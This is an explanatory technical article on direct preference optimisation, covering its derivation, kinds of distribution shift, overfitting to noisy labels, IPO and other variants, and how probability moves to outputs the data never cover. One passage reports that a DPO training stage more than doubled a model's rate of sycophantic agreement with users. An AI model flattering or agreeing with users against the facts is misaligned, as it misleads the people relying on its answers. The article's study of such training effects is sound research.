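# Distribution Shift and Overfitting in Direct Preference Optimisation

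## How direct preference optimisation works and what can shift

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human preferences. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for the same input, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. DPO adjusts the model to favour the preferred outputs, using a loss function like the one that trains an ordinary classifier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it spread quickly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

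The preference pairs are fixed before training starts, so a model can fit them well and still behave badly on other data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learns from and the data it is used on. Overfitting, loosely, is learning something from the training data that does not hold for other data. Both terms cover several problems, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how DPO works.

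### The pipeline that DPO shortens

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the resulting model continues a text rather than answering it. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers teach the model to answer by collecting prompts with good answers and training it to imitate the answers. The training minimises −log π(y | x) averaged over the examples, where x is the prompt, y is the answer, and π is the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs given an input.

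RLHF adds two stages. In the first, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, people mark the better one, and developers train a separate network, the explicit reward model, to score the better answer higher. In the second, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both stages with one, but some developers still use reinforcement learning afterwards. The open OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses, run SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

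### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model gives every output a hidden reward r(x, y) and makes the probability of preferring one output to another depend on the two rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. RLHF fits its explicit reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the pairs, with y⁺ for the preferred output and y⁻ for the rejected one.

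Next comes the goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the SFT model. The KL divergence, the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over outputs drawn from π, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. The setting β controls how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of output it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

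This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β and rearranging turns it into something to minimise, KL(π ‖ πᵣ) − log Z(x), where

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible outputs. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is πᵣ: the reference policy, reweighted in favour of high rewards. The reweighting can be drastic. With β = 1, one extra unit of reward multiplies an output's probability, relative to its rivals, by 2.7; with β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000.

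Nobody can compute Z(x) for text, because the sum runs over every possible answer. DPO gets round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every output to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the policy under training in the place of πᵣ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

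loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The algebra is exact until the last substitution, which replaces an optimal policy with whatever network fits the pairs. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that this substitution drops a constraint. Every solution of the RLHF problem also minimises the DPO loss, but so do other policies.

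### One pair in numbers

The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so both ratios are initially 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.693.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred output y⁺ and −2 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the preferred output about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected output about 1/7.4 of its original probability. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.2, the margin between them is 0.4, and the loss is −log σ(0.4), or about 0.513. The implied probability that people prefer y⁺ has risen only from 50% to 60%. To reach 95%, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 29. With a larger β, the log-ratios need to change less. At β = 0.5, log-ratios of +2 and −2 already give a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.127.

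Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down. The push is proportional to the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong ordering, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.40 in the example. Pairs the model ranks wrongly therefore count for more. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, and the code printed in Lambert simply subtracts one from the other. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred output and −5 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.4 and the same loss of 0.513 as +2 and −2, but with −1 the preferred output has fallen to 37% of its original probability. The lost probability has gone to other outputs, and the loss has no term that controls which ones.

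### Training with and without fresh outputs

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) was the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF when DPO appeared. In each round, the current policy generates answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, estimates the expected score at each token, and the difference between the actual and expected result is the advantage. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. It also clips the update, so that moving a token's probability more than a set fraction away from its value at the start of the round doesn't improve the training objective any further. The updated policy then generates the answers for the next round.

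Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, their advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The reward can come from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs a test, which has made GRPO popular for training models to reason. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) uses the initials GRPO for an unrelated method, a version of DPO that guards against poor results for particular groups of users.

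During training, DPO computes and adjusts the probabilities of outputs already in the dataset, without sampling from the policy. This reduces the computing resources it needs. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count two models in memory for DPO against four for classic RLHF. But nothing scores the outputs the policy would now produce. If the policy develops a new fault, PPO can correct it when the fault appears in the next batch of samples, provided the reward model scores it poorly. In DPO, the fault goes undetected unless it resembles something in the recorded pairs. Online versions of DPO fall between the two designs because they collect new pairs during training.

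### Prompt shift, response shift and preference shift

A preference dataset comes out of a process with separate parts. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write its distribution as a product:

P(prompt) × P(two outputs, given the prompt) × P(label, given the prompt and outputs)

Any of the factors can differ between training and use.

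Prompt shift is a change in the inputs between training and use. For example, a model might be trained on preference pairs of Reddit post summaries and then used to summarise newspaper articles.

Response shift is a change in the outputs being judged or produced while the inputs stay the same. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, created one by having Llama 3 models write new answers to the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. DPO also produces this shift by itself. The policy changes during training while the preference pairs stay fixed, so its outputs drift away from the recorded responses.

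Preference shift is a change in which output people prefer for the same input. Xu and colleagues imagine a training population that mostly likes one completion and a population of users that likes the other, so the correct label flips even though the prompt and outputs stay the same. Improving the model's general ability would not fix this, because the training pairs record the preferences of the wrong people. Jian and Yang treat a change in the mix of user groups as a further level of shift; its effect on the three factors depends on how the groups differ.

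In practice, the shifts tend to happen together. When a chatbot is deployed in a new country, the questions users ask and the answers they prefer both change, so a drop in its ratings is not enough to tell which change caused it.

### Three problems that share the name overfitting

The oldest meaning of overfitting is fitting noise in the labels. If 60 out of 100 people would prefer answer A to answer B, but the dataset records only one person's vote, a model that becomes certain of that vote has fitted noise. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that labels are the main concern. Developers can refresh prompts and outputs by repeating DPO in rounds, but people's preferences are inherently noisy, and more data are unlikely to settle them. Azar and colleagues proved that DPO is especially prone to this problem when labels look unanimous.

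A second problem is that a model can learn patterns peculiar to the training domain, even when the labels are accurate. If annotators' preferred answers tend to be longer, a model can lower its loss by learning to write at length, and it will keep doing so where longer answers aren't better. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens for a simple class of policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. Either the preferred outputs have more of the irrelevant feature on average, or that feature is correlated with a relevant one, so it also predicts which output is preferred.

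*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) notes that the first route opens at the first gradient step. Every margin is zero at the start, so the loss gives every pair the same weight of one half, and the first update follows the average difference between preferred and rejected outputs, whether or not that difference is relevant. Both routes depend only on the distribution that the pairs come from, so collecting more pairs from the same distribution, the usual remedy for fitting noise, does not close them.

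OLMo 3 may be an example from a real pipeline. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the subsequent reinforcement learning. Many of the DPO pairs compared an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, so any habit that distinguishes large models from small ones could help predict which answer was labelled as preferred. Training on these pairs alone led to more sycophancy than training on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. But Moya and colleagues attribute the underlying weakness to learning from comparisons in general, so it may also affect explicit reward models, which learn from comparisons too.

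The third problem is a change in behaviour on outputs absent from the data. An output that appears in no pair adds no term to the loss, but its probability still changes during training because all outputs share the same network weights and their probabilities must sum to one. The policy may therefore end up writing things that no annotator compared, even if the labels are noiseless and the domain is unchanged. Papers on DPO often call this "overfitting", although the term fits poorly because the problem comes from what the data leave undetermined. Zeng and colleagues connect the problem to coverage, meaning how much of the space of possible outputs the preference data include, and warn against using DPO where coverage is poor.

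### The question left open in 2023

Xiao and colleagues include a table that rates out-of-distribution generalisation as "strong" for classic RLHF and "weak" for DPO, citing one study for each rating. That is little evidence for so broad a contrast. The ratings also combine abilities that need to be measured separately, such as whether the implicit reward ranks unfamiliar outputs correctly and whether the policy writes good outputs for unfamiliar prompts.

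The generalisation gap is the score in the training domain minus the score in the new one. A model with a larger gap can still be better in the new domain. For example, a model that falls from 80 to 65 has a gap of 15, but it still outscores a model that falls from 60 to 58, which has a gap of 2. A poor result for DPO is evidence against DPO in particular only if an alternative trained on comparable data does better.

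Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO against PPO on one new domain, news articles, and called the result initial evidence about generalisation. The first open question listed at the end of their paper is how a DPO policy generalises out of distribution compared with one learned from an explicit reward function.

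## Overfitting to the recorded preference labels

A preference pair usually records a single vote, so it doesn't show how divided people are. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that DPO handles such records badly because its β setting loses its effect when the labels look unanimous.

### How unanimous labels cancel β

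Suppose that everyone prefers output y to output y′. In the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r(y) − r(y′)) must then equal 1, which requires an infinite reward difference. The best policy under the KL-penalised objective reweights the reference policy by exp(r/β), which gives

π(y′) / π(y) = [π₀(y′) / π₀(y)] · exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)] / β)

An infinite difference divided by any finite β is still infinite, so the right-hand side is zero. The optimal policy therefore never produces y′, however large β is and however likely y′ was under the reference policy.

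The penalty weakens gradually as agreement grows. If a share p of people prefer y, the reward difference is log [p/(1 − p)], which is finite unless p is 0 or 1. When the reference policy gives two outputs a probability of 0.5 each and β is 10, a very strong penalty, the optimal probability of y is 0.535 if 80% of people prefer it, 0.613 at 99%, 0.666 at 99.9% and 1 at 100%.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which DPO measures preference. They define a general objective, the average of Ψ(p) minus the usual KL penalty. Here p is the probability that the policy's output is preferred to one from the policy that generated the dataset, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, both DPO and RLHF correspond to Ψ(p) = log [p/(1 − p)]. With this Ψ, raising a preference from 50% to 73% counts for about as much as raising it from 99% to 99.6%, and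 Ψ(p) increases without limit as p approaches 100%.

A large population would rarely be unanimous on a real question, but small samples often are. Azar and colleagues give the example of an output that 80% of people prefer to the alternative. A single comparison always yields a recorded frequency of 0% or 100%, and it favours the less popular output 20% of the time. Three comparisons all agree with the majority 51% of the time (0.8³) and all disagree with it slightly less than 1% of the time. If every recorded comparison favours the less popular output, DPO's optimum gives zero probability to the one most people prefer.

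In theory RLHF has the same optimum, so it should fail in the same way. Azar and colleagues think it avoids this in practice because developers regularise the explicit reward model and stop training it before the rewards become extreme. If the learned reward difference is 3, for instance, the best policy in the two-output example still produces y′ 5% of the time at β = 1 and 43% of the time at β = 10. DPO has no separate reward model to limit in this way. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which shares several authors with the original paper, gives the same explanation. However, Azar and colleagues ran no RLHF experiment to test it, and stopping a DPO run early also keeps its implicit rewards finite.

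### A finite target

Their remedy is to replace the logarithmic scale with Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1. They call the resulting method identity preference optimisation (IPO). Let μ be the distribution that produced the outputs in the dataset, and let p(y beats μ) be the probability that people prefer y to a random output from μ. The best policy is then

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(p(y beats μ) / β)

(Azar and colleagues write τ where this formula has β.) Dividing the expression for y by the one for y′ and taking logarithms removes the normalising constant:

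h(y, y′) = [p(y beats μ) − p(y′ beats μ)] / β

Here h(y, y′) is the log-ratio gap, log [π(y)/π₀(y)] − log [π(y′)/π₀(y′)], which DPO multiplies by β to get its margin.

Training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides, but nobody knows the probabilities on the right. Azar and colleagues proved that individual votes can stand in for them. Let I be 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost. Averaged over pairs drawn from μ, the loss (h − I/β)² differs from the ideal one only by a constant, so it has the same minimum. Each recorded pair counts twice, once in each order. With the winner first it contributes (h − 1/β)², and with the loser first it contributes h², because swapping the outputs only changes the sign of h. Averaging the two and completing the square leaves, apart from a constant,

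IPO loss = (h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target is a log-ratio gap of 5. If the gap grows beyond 5, the loss rises and training narrows the gap again. At a gap of 5, DPO is still widening it, and the gradient of its loss with respect to the gap is about three-quarters of its initial size.

The case of two outputs, y and y′, shows how IPO and DPO differ. If everyone prefers y and μ picks each output half the time, y beats a random draw from μ with probability 3/4, because it always beats y′ and a comparison with itself counts as one half. The probability for y′ is 1/4. IPO's optimal probability for y is therefore σ(0.5/β), whereas DPO's is 1 for any β. The same formulas give the results for a preference of 80%.

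| β | DPO, everyone prefers y | IPO, everyone prefers y | DPO, 80% prefer y | IPO, 80% prefer y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.535 | 0.507 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.622 | 0.800 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.999999 | 0.953 |

The contrast is sharpest at high β, which is meant to keep the model close to the reference model, because DPO's optimum does not stay close. At β = 0.1, both methods strongly favour y, and DPO's optimum gives y a probability close to 1 even when a fifth of people prefer the other response. Small samples do not cause this, since RLHF with a perfect reward model would have the same optimum.

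Azar and colleagues also trained small policies with three outputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, for 18,000 steps, repeating each setting with ten random seeds. In the first dataset, *a* was preferred to *b*, *b* to *c* and *a* to *c*, once each. DPO put all the probability on *a* at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy when β was larger. Solving for the minimum of the IPO loss on these pairs gives probabilities for *a* of 0.34 at β = 10, 0.45 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.1.

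In their second experiment, one output, c, never wins. DPO drove c's probability to zero at every β, whereas under IPO the size of the fall depended on β. The dataset printed in the paper contains only two contradictory comparisons between a and b, which would not push c's probability in either direction, so it is probably a misprint and c should lose at least once. The reasoning holds for any dataset in which c loses and never wins, because DPO's loss keeps falling as c's probability shrinks. Azar and colleagues consider this less disruptive than the first case but much more common, because a small dataset drawn from a huge space of outputs will include many that appear once and lose.

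*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's finite target can be too small to correct a pair that the reference policy ranks wrongly. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected output 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, a difference of 6.9 in log-probability. At β = 0.1, IPO's loss reaches zero when training has reduced that difference by 5, which leaves the rejected output almost seven times as likely.

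### Real training runs

The infinite reward difference occurs at the minimum of DPO's loss, but real runs can stop far short of it. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat DPO and IPO as members of one family of losses, each a convex function of β times the log-ratio gap. DPO's logistic loss keeps falling as the gap on a pair widens, but it flattens out, so the gap keeps growing ever more slowly. IPO's squared loss starts to rise once the gap passes its target. Tang and colleagues still expected DPO to behave reasonably well, because people's preferences are almost never unanimous.

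That reply deals with pairs on which annotators really are unanimous, but not with pairs that only look unanimous because few votes were collected. Shared weights may be part of the answer. Azar and colleagues gave each output its own parameter, but a language model uses the same weights for every pair. Opposite votes on similar pairs therefore pull the weights in opposite directions and partly cancel out, unless training continues long enough for the model to memorise each vote separately.

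*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reports something like memorisation that did no obvious harm. Tunstall and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 dialogues and then applied DPO with β = 0.1. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. Each pair matched the top-scoring answer with one of the other three, picked at random. After one epoch (a single pass through the data), the model ranked every training pair correctly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting.

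The model's answers nevertheless improved. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, the score rose from 6.64 after SFT to 7.00 after one epoch of DPO and 7.34 for the final model, after three epochs. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chat answers, the win rate rose from 85.7% after SFT to 86.1% after one epoch and 90.6% after three.

So perfect training accuracy is not in itself a sign of damage. The result doesn't refute Azar and colleagues either, because a pair counts as correct as soon as its margin is above zero, and a model can reach 100% while every log-ratio gap is still modest. GPT-4 also both labelled the training pairs and graded the benchmark answers, so a model that had picked up GPT-4's quirks could score higher because of them. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour long-winded answers and models distilled from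 it. They also found that longer DPO training made the scores worse when SFT had lasted more than one epoch.

Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a standard defence against overfitting, but it requires a way to tell when to stop. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) warn in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's outputs.

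Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems and left language models to future work. Six of that paper's seven authors then joined Tang and colleagues in comparing IPO with DPO on summarisation, using a dataset of human comparisons. They tried a range of β values for each loss and used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to judge the summaries. With every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, reaching a similar peak. The best β was about 1 for IPO's squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. In another comparison on 2,000 summaries, judged by Google's PaLM 2, the methods again performed roughly equally well, and choosing a good β mattered more than choosing a loss.

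Tang and colleagues also point out that IPO's squared penalty applies only to outputs in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF applies to outputs that the current policy produces. On summarisation, the two penalties moved together while the policy stayed near the reference policy, but less closely when β was small and the policy moved further away. Keeping the log-ratio gaps on recorded pairs near a finite target therefore does not guarantee a small KL divergence.

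Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, ran a wider comparison of eight methods, including DPO and IPO. Their main experiments trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and scored it on two benchmarks of open-ended instructions. After they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, every alternative performed similarly to DPO or worse. Performance depended mainly on whether the loss compares the two outputs in a pair, as DPO and IPO do, or scores each output separately.

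These results give little reason to expect better answers from IPO than from properly tuned DPO. They are less informative about fitting noise, because neither study varied the share of wrong labels.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Another approach keeps DPO's logistic loss but assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) lists several such methods and cites estimates that more than a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of human comparisons, are noisy.

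The simplest is label smoothing, which Mitchell applied to DPO in 2023 under the name cDPO. Where m is the implicit reward margin, the loss for a pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

The second term grows as the model becomes more certain, and the loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the target margin is log 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 22 at β = 0.1. Smoothing therefore makes the target gap finite, as IPO does, but more than four times as large as IPO's.

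Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO (2024) instead corrects the bias that flipped labels introduce:

[−(1 − ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

If each label flips independently with probability ε, the average of this loss over the flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels. The effects of wrong labels cancel out on average, but only if the model pools information across many similar pairs. On a single pair with one label, the corrected loss falls without limit as m grows. Its slope approaches a negative constant (−0.125 when ε = 0.1), whereas the slope of DPO's loss approaches zero. So rDPO removes a bias from the average but leaves the incentive that Azar and colleagues described, and a model able to memorise individual labels could still become certain of them. Both methods also need an estimate of ε, which a dataset with one label per pair does not directly provide.

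### Bounds for noisy labels and finite data

Im and Li give conditions under which ordinary DPO can learn from noisy labels without correction. They study a simplified task in which a model chooses between two one-token responses, and prompts fall into two groups with opposite correct answers. They assume that the model's internal representations of each group cluster around their own direction on a high-dimensional sphere. They checked this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the representations had nearly equal lengths and pointed in similar directions within each group. Their analysis covers a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

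Let N be the number of pairs, d the number of dimensions and γ a measure of how tightly the groups cluster. If the two groups point in sufficiently different directions and the share of flipped labels satisfies

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · [(2 + γ)/γ] · √(log N / N)

for some constant C, then with high probability the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly is at most

c · exp(−dγ² / [5(2 + γ)])

where c is another constant. The second expression does not contain ε. Below the threshold, noise barely affects the guarantee, and with more data the threshold moves closer to 50%, the point at which labels carry no information. Tolerating more noise is expensive, though. The number of pairs required grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so going from 10% to 40% flipped labels takes about 16 times as much data.

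The bound covers a family of losses that includes both DPO and IPO. To test it, Im and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B for two epochs on statements about AI behaviour, flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With both DPO and IPO, accuracy held up longer for a behaviour whose positive and negative examples were far apart in the model's representations than for one whose examples were close together. Of three Llama models, the one with the widest separation was the most robust to flipped labels and the one with the narrowest was the least robust. These experiments support the idea that the effects of wrong labels can cancel out when a model groups similar cases together. The theory has little bearing on a run like Zephyr's, where training continued after the model had fitted every pair, and it assumes that new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs.

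*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the two-cluster setting and bounds how far DPO's loss on new pairs can exceed the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. The bound has three parts. The first comes from the network's limited capacity to represent the best rewards, and shrinks as the network grows. The second comes from the limited number of pairs. The third measures how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits people's preferences, and neither a larger network nor more data reduces it.

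Wills and colleagues call this third quantity triangle-curl. For three outputs, it is the sum of the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the Bradley-Terry model, each output has a single reward and the log-odds are differences in reward, so they cancel and the sum is zero. In a cycle where each output beats the next 75% of the time, the sum is 3.3. The lowest loss any set of rewards can achieve on this cycle is 0.693, by predicting a tie for every pair, whereas a predictor free of the Bradley-Terry model could reach 0.562. The sum can also be nonzero without a cycle. If 75% prefer a to b and 75% prefer b to c, the sum is zero only if 90% prefer a to c, as the model predicts.

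Wills and colleagues clip every reward to between −B and B to obtain the finite-sample bound. Clipping also rules out infinite rewards when a single vote makes a divided preference look unanimous. They also assume that true preferences are never unanimous, so their theorem doesn't cover the case Azar and colleagues began with.

The guarantee is loose at realistic dataset sizes. With 64,000 pairs, B = 5 and 95% confidence, one of the sampling terms alone allows an excess loss of 0.11, which permits an accuracy 46 percentage points below the best achievable. Random guessing, which scores 50%, can fall short by at most 50 points. The bound is more useful for separating the sources of error than for predicting a particular model's results. Accuracy here measures only how often the policy has raised the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference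 policy. Wills and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model writes better answers.

Barla and colleagues analyse the quality of the policy's outputs directly, and their criticism applies to RLHF as well as DPO. Both methods treat an estimated reward as if it were exact. When one output's estimated reward is slightly higher than another's but rests on much less evidence, both methods favour the first output, although the second is the safer choice. As a result, DPO's finite-sample guarantee requires data that cover every policy it might choose, including bad ones, because a label that happens to favour a rarely sampled output can lead DPO to choose a bad policy.

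Barla and colleagues propose an alternative, PEPO, which divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and uses a DPO-style method to train a small add-on to the model on each subset. It puts the resulting policies on a common scale, then gives each output a probability proportional to the lowest value that any of them assigns. A misleading preference label appears in only one subset, so it can inflate an output's probability in one policy without raising the minimum. Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can perform comparably to any policy that the data cover well, even if coverage elsewhere is poor. The proof is for a tabular setting, in which every combination of prompt and output has its own entry instead of sharing a network's weights. In their experiments on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, PEPO outperformed DPO.

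## Responses that the preference data never covers

Even perfectly accurate labels describe only the answers that annotators compared. UltraFeedback contains four answers to each prompt, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible 100-token answers. A policy trained with DPO gives some probability to all the answers outside the dataset, and the loss does little to determine how much.

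### What the loss leaves undetermined

Suppose 80% of people prefer output y₁ to y₂, the dataset has enough votes to show this, and the reference policy gives the two outputs equal probability. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when y₁ is four times as likely as y₂. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 satisfy this, but so do 0.4 and 0.1, and 0.08 and 0.02. The last pair leaves 90% of the probability for outputs that nobody compared.

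*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the general case. It represents each preference pair as a vector with one entry for every combination of prompt and output: +1 for the preferred output, −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else. The loss depends only on the dot product of each pair vector with the vector of the policy's log-ratios. There are far fewer pairs than possible outputs, so many changes to the log-ratios leave the loss unchanged. The probabilities must still sum to one, but those of unseen outputs can change to make up the difference. In the paper's smallest example, one vote favours y₁ over y₂ and another favours y₂ over y₁. With a uniform reference policy, the loss is lowest whenever the two are equally likely, whether each has half the probability or almost none.

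An explicit reward model has a similar gap, because no comparison determines its score for an output that is missing from the preference data. However, RLHF's KL penalty still applies to such outputs when the policy generates them.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) formalise this difference in Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. The theorem states that if a reward model fits the preference pairs as well as possible, the policy that best solves the KL-penalised problem for that reward model also minimises the DPO loss. It also states that the DPO loss is minimised by other policies, which do not solve the KL-penalised problem for any such reward model.

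The first half follows from the derivation of DPO, in which every policy corresponds to a reward function with the same loss, and vice versa. Both methods therefore have the same lowest achievable loss, and a policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model achieves it.

Xu and colleagues give an example with three outputs. The dataset has a single pair, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂, and the reference policy never produces y₃.

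| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, the DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β). This reaches its minimum of zero when b = 0, for any positive a. A policy can therefore fit the data perfectly while producing y₃ 90% of the time. The KL penalty rules this out in RLHF, because the divergence is infinite if the policy gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

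Xu and colleagues also trained small neural networks on eight prompts, each with eight possible responses, one of which was the best. A random dataset covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of some responses outside the dataset, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also scored some responses outside the dataset too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probability low, and PPO learned the best policy.

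### Where gradient descent ends up

The theorem describes the set of policies that minimise the loss, whereas training starts at the reference policy and follows the gradient. Suppose there are three outputs, each with its own score, and each output's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Each gradient step raises the score of y₁, lowers that of y₂ by the same amount and leaves that of y₃ unchanged. If the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the probability of y₃ only falls, reaching 0.03 when the other two scores have each moved by 2. If they are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, so that the reference policy favours the rejected output, y₂ at first loses more probability than y₁ gains, and the probability of y₃ rises to 0.15 before falling towards zero. Both paths end with nearly all the probability on y₁, far from the policy that produces y₃ 90% of the time.

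Language models, however, share weights across outputs instead of having a separate score for each. Rafailov and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on a small decision tree with three choices at each step. The data contained one preference between two paths through the tree. After SFT on the preferred path, they applied DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss stops falling once the margin passes a threshold. All three put substantial probability on some paths absent from the data, while the two recorded paths became less likely (a case of likelihood displacement). Gradient descent can therefore shift probability to responses outside the data, as the theorem allows, when outputs share weights, but neither toy experiment shows how large this shift would be in a large model.

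The three-output example also depends on the reference policy giving y₃ zero probability. A language model gives every possible output some probability, so the KL divergence is never infinite. Suppose the reference policy gives y₃ a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between y₁ and y₂. The policy that produces y₃ 90% of the time then has a KL divergence of about 6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.6. If the reward model scored y₃ one unit above y₁, PPO would also improve its objective by moving to that policy. The penalty protects RLHF only if it outweighs the reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar outputs.

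### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) ask in *The Importance of Online Data* how much coverage each method needs. They assume the recorded outputs came from the reference policy and define two conditions.

Global coverage means that some constant C satisfies

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C

for every possible policy π, every prompt and every output. Since a policy could put all its probability on any single output, the reference policy must give every output a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires the same kind of bound only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below a set limit.

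Their counterexample shows that DPO can fail without global coverage, and unlike the example in Xu and colleagues, it does not need unanimous preferences. The reference policy again produces only y₁ and y₂. DPO has learned implicit rewards for both that are too low by a small amount e. Each response's probability is therefore exp(−e/β) times its correct value, and the remaining probability goes to y₃. With β = 0.1, y₃ receives 9.5% of the probability if e is 0.01 and 63% if e is 0.1. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, so the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

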